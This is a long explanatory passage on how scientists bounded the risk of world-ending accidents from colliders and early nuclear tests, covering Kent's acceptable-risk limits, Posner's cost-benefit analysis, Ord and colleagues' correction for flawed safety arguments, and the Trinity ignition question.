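On the weakest assumptions in the first version, if a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, we would expect cosmic rays to have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon could have survived only if they had made none. When one expects $K$ independent random events, the chance that none happens is $e^{-K}$, so the Moon's chance of surviving would be about $e^{-10000}$, which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

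Such a tiny number seems to leave plenty of room. One might think that a small risk at RHIC would be nearly as hard to reconcile with the Moon's survival as a large one. But if $q$ is the probability of catastrophe at RHIC, it multiplies the exponent:

$$P(\text{Moon survives}) \approx e^{-10000\,q}.$$

The Moon's chance of surviving is about $4\times10^{-44}$ at $q = 0.01$ and one in 22,000 at $q = 0.001$. It rises to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, at $q = 0.0001$, and to 0.90 at $q = 0.00001$. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a 1% risk, but hardly any evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

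Kent also noted that a standard statistical method would give weaker bounds than the paper's. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires a value of $q$ at which the Moon would have had only a 5% chance of surviving, and that value is three in 10,000. The same adjustment turns the revised paper's $10^{-5}$ into $3\times10^{-5}$. This factor of three hardly matters here. It matters more that the Moon would very probably have survived at any risk well below the bound, so its survival is almost no help in telling those risks apart. Any confidence that the true risk is lower has to come from elsewhere, such as the theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

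### 120 expected deaths

Kent proposed judging a bound by the number of deaths one would expect if the risk were as high as the bound allows:

$$E = pN,$$

where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe and $N$ is the world's population, then about six billion. For the main bound from Dar and colleagues, this gives 120 deaths. The weakest lunar bound in the revised paper gives 60,000, and the strongest gives about an eighth of a death. To keep the figure below one, $p$ has to be less than about $1.6\times10^{-10}$.

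Kent argued that a one in 50 million chance of catastrophe at RHIC should be taken more seriously than people take chances that small in their own lives. He compared it to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. His argument has two premises. The first is that a society should not prefer a gamble to getting the gamble's average result for certain. This is ordinary risk aversion, which is also why people buy insurance even though insurers profit on average. The second is that killing $N$ people is at least $N$ times as bad as killing one. Together they imply that a $2\times10^{-8}$ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought RHIC clearly would not have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would set the limit somewhere below about ten certain deaths.

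Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN theorists, rejected the whole calculation. *New Scientist* reported in 2000 that he thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The result, 120, is the highest figure the evidence allows. His objection would be fair if anyone had presented it as a forecast, but no one did, and Kent himself wrote that the risk is precisely zero if current theory is correct.

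But Dar and colleagues had called their bound "safe and stringent", and others had suggested that it was reassuring enough by itself. Someone who relies only on a bound has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound. Multiplying the bound by the population is therefore a fair test of whether it is reassuring enough by itself, but not of whether RHIC was safe, because the theoretical arguments are also evidence of safety. Kent allowed that theory and observation together might be convincing where neither was alone, but he warned that they are not independent, since the bounds rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets would behave.

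### Radiation rules and future generations

Existing safety policy gave Kent a much stricter limit. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below $10^{-5}$ a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it fell below $10^{-6}$. These figures apply to the people most at risk, usually between a few and a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten. Kent read this as a refusal to accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same rule gives

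$$10^{-6} \times \frac{5}{6\times10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15}\ \text{per year}.$$

He concluded that an acceptable bound should be far below this. The main bound from Dar and colleagues, $2\times10^{-9}$ a year, is two million times higher.

The scaling is open to challenge because one can also read the waste rules as limiting the risk to each exposed person. RHIC easily meets that standard. Even at the bound from Dar and colleagues, each person's yearly risk of dying would be 500 times lower than one in a million. Kent's limit follows only if the number of people who would die together also matters. His argument about the 120 deaths gives reasons to think it does, but the rules alone don't establish it.

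Kent went further by counting people who would never be born. If ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of a century, the number of lives lost would be

$$\frac{10^{10} \times 10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{17},$$

or ten million times as many as are alive today. Dividing the previous limit by ten million gives $10^{-22}$ a year, and again he wanted a bound far below it. He ignored the possibility that people might settle other planets, which would make the loss larger still.

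Kent acknowledged that this step was controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss when a person never exists. He pointed out that the waste rules protect future people at least as much as those living now, but this is weak support, because protecting people who will be alive later is different from making sure that they come into existence. He also suggested asking whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet fit for life. Anyone who answers no has little reason to accept the stricter limit, and Kent did not claim to know what most people would say.

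Kent's comparison leaves out the strongest figure in the revised Brookhaven paper, the $10^{-21}$ that Busza and colleagues derived from observations of stars. Spread over ten years, this is $10^{-22}$ a year, which is ten million times lower than the limit Kent derived from radiation policy and about equal to the limit that counts future lives. Astronomical evidence can therefore come close to meeting even an extremely strict standard, provided that iron can stand in for gold and that strangelets last long enough to end up in stars. But nobody could be sure enough of those two assumptions to put the chance of their being wrong at around $10^{-21}$ as well.

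### Benefits, progress and asteroids

Limits as low as these attracted several objections, which Kent set out and tried to answer.

One objection was that Kent had counted the possible harm but not the value of the experiment. He agreed that this could matter for the strictest limits. Basic research has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that chance need not be small compared with $10^{-15}$. It also has some chance of leading to something terrible, and nobody can foresee which will happen. He did not think the objection affected his argument about the 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 bystanders already know that the physics is worth something. Benefits can also only make a risk worth taking, not negligible, and the physicists had not argued that RHIC was worth a risk.

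Another worry was that rules this strict would halt science. Kent replied that nobody had shown this. He thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC a great deal. He accepted that some interesting experiments would be delayed or never happen, and he was willing to reconsider if a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently. His answer is reasonable for colliders, because nature provides so much evidence about them, but it is less persuasive for a new technology with no natural counterpart, where it may be impossible to establish a bound of $10^{-15}$ however long one studies it.

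People at the laboratories seem to have been most drawn to the objection that nature already exposes us to larger risks. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and the impact might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some chance that people would survive, Kent put the risk of extinction from such impacts at $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-9}$ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about $10^{-9}$ a year or, in a stricter version, far below that. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed versions of this test as a possible justification for the RHIC bounds. The main bound from Dar and colleagues, $2\times10^{-9}$, would not quite meet the test because it is twice the limit.

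Kent thought the test irrational, though he admitted that many thoughtful people found it reasonable. Everyone alive will probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not be excused because those deaths were barely noticeable among the natural ones. Comparing a risk with a background risk can help people grasp how small it is, but it doesn't justify adding to the background risk. Society also doesn't simply put up with the risk from asteroids. Astronomers search for dangerous ones, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

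### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried to settle the question by comparing costs and benefits in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007) goes through the figures in *The Big One*, a long review of the book.

Posner valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion. He took six billion deaths, doubled that number to allow for future lives, and multiplied by $50,000 a life. Economists usually value a life in a rich country at several million dollars, based on what people pay to avoid small dangers. Posner argued for reducing that value a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such remote risks. Parson found none of his reasons "remotely persuasive".

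Posner used an annual probability of $10^{-7}$ for a strangelet disaster. This makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years, discounted at 3%. He supposed that RHIC's research was worth $250 million a year, which left a net benefit of about $400 million after the cost of the machine. Subtracting the expected loss from a disaster left a net loss of $100 million, so on these figures RHIC should not have been running.

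Parson showed that the answer changes easily with the assumptions. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider is not worth its cost even with no risk. If the probability is the main bound from Dar and colleagues, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth having. Using the usual dollar values for a life would increase the expected loss 40 to 100 times, to at least $20 billion at a probability of $10^{-7}$ a year.

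Changing the period that the probability covers is enough to reverse the verdict on RHIC. Parson's calculations treat one in ten million as a yearly probability, but Hemel's *Harvard Crimson* article, *The End of the World As We Know It?*, reports it as the probability for a decade. That would reduce the expected loss to about $50 million and give RHIC a net benefit of about $350 million.

The more basic problem is that Posner chose one in ten million as a figure between the two physics teams' upper bounds and used it as an estimate, although the true value could be far below both. Hemel consulted physicists at Harvard. John Huth, the department chairman, called the risk "for all intents and purposes, zero", and Gary Feldman wrote that risk–benefit analysis does not help when the risk is that close to zero.

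Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, explains why the odds of a collider disaster differ from lottery odds. Posner had cited a yearly bound of one in five million, which matches what Dar and colleagues found for slow destruction. Someone eventually wins a lottery with those odds. But the laws of nature either allow dangerous strangelets at RHIC or they don't. If they don't, the machine could run forever without harm, so the bound mostly reflects ignorance of those laws.

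The number still matters to a single decision, since a one-in-five-million chance that the laws of physics make collisions deadly is as bad as the same chance of an unlucky collision. But physicists may be able to reduce their uncertainty about the laws by studying strange matter before they switch on a collider, as Kent wanted them to, whereas no study can tell them in advance how a chance event will turn out.

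Posner also proposed a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid projects posing an "undue risk to human survival". The board would still have to decide what was undue, and his method doesn't help much with that. Parson concluded that specific calculations were unlikely to decide such a question, except when people constructed them to justify a choice they had already made. He thought the real disagreement was between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge. That seems right for RHIC, where every important input was uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Still, Posner's calculation forced people to ask what the experiment was worth, which the physicists' reviews had not done.

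### Claiming that there is no conceivable risk

CERN's reviewers avoided these arguments by not giving a number. They wrote in their 2003 report that black hole production "does not present a conceivable risk at the LHC", as Johnson quotes it. This approach has some merit, because it expresses what the reviewers believed, whereas a bound of one in 50 million sounds like an admission that the danger is real. People also readily mistake a bound for an estimate, as Posner did with the RHIC figures. Admitting uncertainty in words can also alarm people. In 1999 the *Sunday Times* quoted a physicist, John Nelson, as calling any risk from RHIC "astonishingly unlikely" and adding that he could not prove it. Kapusta thought this would not comfort a layperson much, and when he said so in a speech six years later, Nelson shouted from the audience that he had been misquoted. Kapusta still ended his own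 article by saying that he did not believe the LHC would end the world but could not prove it.

The disadvantage is that nobody can compare "no conceivable risk" with a limit, whether the limit is one expected death or $10^{-15}$ a year. Having said that no risk was conceivable, CERN also could not concede any doubt without seeming to contradict itself. After Unruh and Schützhold questioned Hawking radiation in 2004, Walter Wagner cited their paper as undermining CERN's case. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. If the 2003 report had put the chance of evaporation at, say, 99.9%, CERN could have lowered the figure a little and explained why.

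It can also be unclear from a verbal assessment how sure the experts are. In 1978 a committee at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California considered whether the Bevalac, an early heavy-ion accelerator, might create a super-dense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. In its one-page position paper, which Kapusta reprints, the committee reported unanimous agreement that such matter "would not be formed", but three paragraphs later it dismissed the need for precautions against "the remote possibility" of its formation. A reader cannot tell whether the committee thought the disaster impossible or just very improbable, and the difference would matter when applying even the most lenient of these limits.

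Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable risk bounds before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He did not expect everyone to settle on a figure such as $10^{-20}$. But if even a rough limit had existed in 1999, Busza and colleagues could have compared one in 10,000 with it before calling that figure comfortable.

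## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

A bound on the risk can meet the strictest of Kent's limits and still mislead, because whoever derived it may have made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), written the year the LHC started, examines how much that possibility matters. It points out that the probability experts calculate for a disaster is its probability if their argument is sound.

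Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. The experts have estimated $P(X\mid A)$, but someone deciding whether to go ahead needs $P(X)$. The formula linking them is

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A),$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of having a serious flaw. The reader also thinks a disaster unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that at one in a thousand too. Then

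$$P(X) = 0.999\times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times10^{-6}.$$

This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The reader's total would therefore barely change if the experts cut their own figure to one in a trillion, or even if they declared the disaster impossible and so set $P(X\mid A)$ to zero.

If a safety argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises that estimate, because the true probability could be much higher but only negligibly lower. For most estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the experts had overstated the risk. For a risk that experts already put at 10%, correcting for possible flaws changes the estimate too little to matter.

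### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general science, such as Newton's laws. The model applies it to a particular case. To predict an asteroid's path, for example, someone has to decide which planets to include. The calculation works out what the model implies. A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, since Newton's laws are not exactly true and still predict asteroids well. If $T$ and $M$ mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and $C$ that the calculation is correct, then

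$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C).$$

The chance of an arithmetic slip doesn't depend on the physics, but a model built on an inadequate theory will probably be inadequate too.

Ord and colleagues' example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist who calculated from the heat coming out of the ground that the Earth was some tens of millions of years old. The true figure is 4.5 billion. Kelvin's main mistake was to assume a rigid Earth in which heat moves only by conduction. His former assistant John Perry found in 1894 that if the interior could flow and carry heat upward, the same measurements were consistent with an age of two or three billion years. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also identifies this as the primary error. Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats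 the Earth from inside. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) shows that including radioactive heat would hardly have changed his answer, because in 100 million years conduction can draw heat only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so. The error was therefore in Kelvin's model of the Earth rather than in the theory of heat. A better example of a failure of theory from his work is his estimate that the Sun could have shone for at most 100 million years, which was wrong because nobody knew about nuclear fusion.

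Their example of a model failure has not held up well either. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

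*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) disputes the standard explanation, which is that the designers had misjudged lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the bomb's fuel. Fast neutrons can break up lithium-7 and produce tritium, which fuses readily. Ord and colleagues accepted this explanation, and many histories repeat it. But when the explosion was recalculated with modern Los Alamos codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. The old explanation was easy to believe because physicists really had known little about lithium-7. Their estimate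 of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

So two of the best-known cases of expert error have been explained wrongly, and at Los Alamos the wrong explanation had appeared in internal documents. Even so, skilled physicists who knew that lives depended on the answer were wrong about Bravo by about a factor of two, which is more than the lowest safety factor, 1.6, in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 1946 report used deliberately pessimistic inputs while the Bravo designers were making a best estimate, but it shows why pessimistic inputs were needed.

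Calculation errors are more mundane. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the collider debate, the RHIC reviewers' black hole ratio was wrong by a factor of more than ten billion, in the cautious direction. Johnson also found that a physicist's book defending the LHC gave five light years as 48 million kilometres, about a million times too short.

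Computers can now catch mistakes like these by checking a proof step by step, and mathematicians use the method on major results. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) applied it to a widely cited 2006 physics paper and found that the paper's main theorem was false. But people choose the assumptions that a machine-checked proof starts from, so checking Kelvin's calculation this way would have confirmed his answer.

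### How often arguments fail

Nobody keeps statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at errors in other fields. One study found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Physicists also make mistakes when they write problems for testing AI systems. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six sets of these problems and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions.

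These comparisons give only a rough idea of $P(\neg A)$ for a collider review. Johnson acknowledges that CERN could fairly object to the use of the retraction rate, since more people had scrutinised its black hole paper than scrutinise a typical medical article, but he doubts that many of them had both the training and the incentive to check it thoroughly. A more basic difficulty is that most errors don't matter here, because a flaw is serious only if it is large enough to threaten the conclusion and understates the risk. The error in the black hole ratio was enormous, but it did not understate the risk.

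The Oxford group applied their method first to the argument by Dar and colleagues that strangelets from RHIC would not destroy the Earth. By their count it takes about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{30} \approx 0.3\%.$$

They wrote that a 0.3% chance of a flaw would easily overshadow the bound that Dar and colleagues had reached, $2\times10^{-9}$ a year. The bound is a chance of disaster, so one has to multiply the 0.3% by the chance of disaster given a flaw, $P(X\mid\neg A)$, before comparing them. The product reaches $2\times10^{-9}$ once $P(X\mid\neg A)$ is about one in 1.5 million. Unless someone has grounds for a lower figure, the bound is a poor guide to the actual risk.

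They also cited Tegmark and Bostrom, who showed five years after RHIC started running that earlier safety arguments had ignored observer selection. This is good evidence that experts miss things, but weaker evidence that what they miss is dangerous, because correcting the mistake reduced the safety margin only slightly.

### The number nobody knows how to set

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. With a world population of 6.5 billion, a limit of $l$ expected deaths requires

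$$P(X\mid\neg A)\,P(\neg A) \le \frac{l}{6.5\times10^{9}} \approx 1.5\times10^{-10}\,l.$$

If the limit is 1,000 deaths, the chance of a serious error multiplied by the chance of disaster given an error must be below $1.5\times10^{-7}$. They were willing to suppose that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's has a serious error, so the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15%. Kent had guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths, and a limit of ten makes the requirement a hundred times stricter.

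| Chance of a serious flaw | Highest acceptable chance of disaster given a flaw, for 1,000 deaths | The same, for 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0015% | 0.000015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% | 0.00015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.0015% |

Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to go below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word, and that going ahead on that report alone would require more work on each of these numbers.

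But they had no substantive argument for a higher figure either. They admitted that people have very little idea what value to give $P(X\mid\neg A)$, and their one in a thousand was only an illustration. Ord did estimate the overall risk. According to a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he put the chance of disaster from switching on the LHC between one in 10,000 and one in a million. If the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, that implies a chance of disaster given a flaw of between 0.1% and 10%. Ten percent seems very high for a hazard that can only occur if several speculative ideas are true.

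It may help to split $P(X\mid\neg A)$ into the chance that a flaw removes the reason for thinking the experiment safe and the chance that, without that reason, the experiment is in fact dangerous. If these are one in ten and one in 10,000, $P(X\mid\neg A)$ is $10^{-5}$. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the expected number of deaths is 6.5. If the two chances are instead 50% and 1%, with the same chance of a flaw, it is 3,250. Neither pair of guesses is obviously unreasonable, but only the first satisfies a limit of 1,000 expected deaths.

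The record of past mistakes doesn't show which pair is better. Critics found several flaws in the collider arguments, and the conclusion held each time. But a few cases can't establish a rate as low as 0.15%, and nobody would have survived to record a catastrophe.

Sometimes the reassuring conclusion is false. In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear an explosive chain reaction in uranium. French physicists had tried to sustain a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, but it died out because the neutrons were too fast. According to the article, most scientists thought this result probably held in general. Within three years a team in Chicago had built a working reactor that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and within five there was a bomb made with material that fast neutrons can split. The French experiment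 was sound, but its result held only for conditions that people could change.

In an earlier blog post, *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), Sandberg had explained why the missing probability is so hard to set. He imagined an urn with ten black balls and ten white ones. The chance of drawing white is one half until a demon tampers with the urn. The demon may have added balls, perhaps red ones, or even frogs. Without a list of what might be in the urn, there is no obvious way to assign probabilities, and a failed safety argument leaves people in much the same position. He also noticed that people give a danger some weight once somebody names it, even when they have learned nothing about whether it is real. He expected people to muddle on cautiously in practice, guided by how similar ventures had turned out.

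One could instead try to list the theories under which the experiment would be dangerous and estimate how likely each one is. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, asks whether people should take seriously the large risks that improbable theories predict. Listing theories works for a scenario such as Plaga's, which depends on a definite model that other physicists can examine, but it can't assign a probability to theories that nobody has thought of yet.

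Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis on the LHC controversy, avoids these probabilities and proposes that the law examine the reliability of the people, organisations and scientific work behind a safety assessment. Johnson suggests looking at signs such as how new the underlying theory is and how quickly physicists are publishing papers that dispute it. That seems a sensible way to decide whether an argument needs more checking, but it doesn't establish how much checking is enough.

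### Dropping a pencil

Mangano, whose black hole paper with Giddings had just appeared, heard Ord present the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. According to *Reason*, Mangano objected furiously that he could apply the one-in-a-thousand figure "to everything". Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence, but he could not think of another example when the reporter asked him for one.

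Ord's reply explains when the correction is worth making, but not how to tell which experiments threaten humanity. In their paper, Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Their reason is that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel.

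This is a good answer for pencils, but for colliders it depends on what counts as "plausible". Physicists had described ways in which running a collider might do harm, and nobody had described an equally specific way in which leaving it off would, so the risks don't obviously cancel. But the mechanisms were speculative, and CERN's physicists would have said they were no more plausible than a deadly pencil. Someone has to judge how seriously to take a proposed mechanism before applying the formula.

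Sandberg later tried, with little success, to find a probability threshold below which one could ignore a proposed danger. He tested the idea on the risk that somebody summons an army of demons. Most scientists would give this a negligible probability, but many people sincerely believe in demons. Someone who gives those people even a 1% chance of being right must put the risk at about 1%, which is far too high to ignore, and then has to treat every other strange belief the same way. One can avoid this by being almost certain that the believers are wrong, which Sandberg considered a bold claim about a common belief. Most people would readily make that claim, and physicists who dismissed the collider fears made a similar one with better evidence.

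Another objection is that the argument applies to itself, because Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They agreed, and calculated what would follow if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value after all. In their original example the probability becomes

$$0.9\times10^{-9} + 0.1\times10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. That deals with doubts about the method, but not with doubts about the inputs. If the right value for $P(X\mid\neg A)$ in the example were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the corrected risk would be only two in a billion, and the report's own figure would have been nearly right.

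### How independent the layers are

Since no argument can be free of doubt, the objection that the situation is hopeless has some force. Ord and colleagues replied that a second argument can shrink the doubt that the first one leaves:

$$P(\neg A_1, \neg A_2) = P(\neg A_1)\,P(\neg A_2\mid \neg A_1).$$

If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the second fails in one out of ten cases in which the first does, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. The second argument then reduces the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, although each argument is as reliable as before.

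The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *What are the odds?* (2025), an analysis of existential risk from AI, works through a case with four layers of protection. If each layer independently has a 50% chance of failing, all four fail 6.25% of the time. But suppose the last layer could work in two equally likely ways, one of which is impossible once an earlier layer has failed. The last layer then has a 75% chance of failing if the first three have failed, and the chance that all four fail rises to about 9.4%.

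Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for arguing in layers. In theory those layers are fairly independent, because the behaviour of white dwarfs has little to do with whether black holes evaporate. But the same two physicists worked out the whole case, so a mistaken habit of thought could have affected several layers at once. Johnson also noticed that Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs. If that paper were wrong, the other three stars would be enough, provided the data on them are right, but eight stars from several unconnected surveys would have been more reassuring.

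Two arguments can agree and both be wrong, even if they fail for unrelated reasons. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age roughly matched his estimate of the Earth's, and American Scientist suggests that the match strengthened his confidence. His estimate for the Sun was wrong because he didn't know about fusion, and his estimate for the Earth was wrong because he ignored flow inside it. A second argument adds much support only if it would probably have been right on its own, and physicists in the 1860s knew too little about the inside of the Sun or the Earth for either estimate to be likely to be right.

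Different kinds of error call for different checks. Repeating a calculation will catch slips but will also repeat the model's assumptions. A different model, built by different people, may reveal those assumptions, as Weaver and Wood's analysis did for some of the questions the 1946 report left open. If the underlying theory is wrong, more calculation is unlikely to reveal it, and observations that don't depend on the theory are more useful. This is why the cosmic-ray argument was valuable for colliders. Sandberg has suggested that several independent bounds may be the only way to conclude reliably that something is safe.

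Ord and colleagues also recommended splitting the experts into two teams, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to demonstrate a danger, and having them criticise each other's work. They thought methods like these could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but offered no evidence for that figure. Perry was something like such a critic for Kelvin. He tried to persuade Kelvin in person and by letter, and published his criticism in *Nature* only after Kelvin had dismissed it. Perry wrote there that he used to tell geologists it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculations. He was right about the calculations, but almost nobody followed him in questioning Kelvin's assumptions.

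## Who had to be convinced, and what convinced them

Most people who depend on a safety argument cannot check it for mistakes like Kelvin's, so they have to decide whom to believe. At Los Alamos, a small circle of scientists and officials settled the question of atmospheric ignition in secret. The debate over collider safety involved laboratory directors, government delegates, journalists and judges, most of whom could not follow the calculations.

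### A secret question, 1942 to 1946

At Berkeley in July 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the air. Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan, where Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, was on holiday. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which follows Compton's later account, Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk privately. Oppenheimer asked whether a bomb might start a runaway reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air.

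Bethe thought the trip was unnecessary. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes. In 1991 he laughed and called the idea "absolute nonsense", according to the transcript in John Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Bethe was speaking decades later, when it was easy to sound certain, but Robert Serber, who was also at Berkeley that summer, remembered the question lasting only a few hours, until Bethe put in the numbers. Bethe's calculation relied on the electrical repulsion between nitrogen nuclei.

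Compton was more worried. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), he wrote that the bombs must never be made unless Oppenheimer's group reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe recalled in 1991 that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's later, better ones, so he had to take the conclusion on trust.

Little is known about Konopinski's wartime work. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943, but he has seen only a reference to it. He thinks the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar to that of the formal report, but he is not sure it was the same.

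The formal report is dated 14 August 1946, almost 13 months after Trinity. Popular accounts often misdate it. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, puts it six months before the test. This error makes the Trinity decision look better documented than it was, because the report recorded a conclusion the project had already acted on. Teller suggested that the case had been weaker in 1945. In October of that year, he told Fermi that the first test had carried greater risks than a hydrogen bomb would, because it relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein adds that Teller had a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty, since it made his present certainty more impressive.

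By the time of the test, atmospheric ignition had become a joke. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or just New Mexico, which annoyed General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project. Scientific American describes Fermi as mocking Teller's concerns. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior organiser of wartime science, heard people joking about it a few minutes before the explosion. Conant was a chemist and had presumably accepted the physicists' word that the atmosphere would not ignite. But he had expected a quick flash, and when white light filled the sky for what seemed like seconds, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

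Groves and Conant knew about the question, and Serber recalled that officials asked about it from time to time after it appeared in a document sent to Washington. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence for his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the scientists ever asked civilian leaders whether to accept the risk. In Germany the question apparently reached Hitler. Inside Science quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, his armaments minister, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of turning the Earth into a star. Germany gave up on a bomb mostly for logistical reasons, so this fear probably made little difference there either.

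In early 1946 the US military was preparing to explode a bomb under water at Bikini. Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, feared that it might ignite the sea and wrote to Bethe. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Wellerstein thinks Bridgman worried less about the end of the world than about a public backlash against science if people learned that the assurances had been flimsy. Groves received the letter in March, and Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted the formal report. If so, the report came too late. It is dated three weeks after the underwater test, which took place on 25 July and was the fifth nuclear explosion.

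### Compton's three in a million

The figure usually quoted for the risk at Trinity comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck gave it in her own words, as a limit that Compton had set and calculation had narrowly met. The figure fits poorly with the rest of the article, where Compton says that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of mankind. It also doesn't match the condition in his memoir, which has no number.

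Adrian Kent tried to find out where the figure came from. In April 2000 he asked Bethe through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried, and he reports the answer in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". He thought the analysis did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities, because no bomb could plausibly create the necessary conditions. Kent agreed that no sensible calculation could have produced such a figure, and he found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive one.

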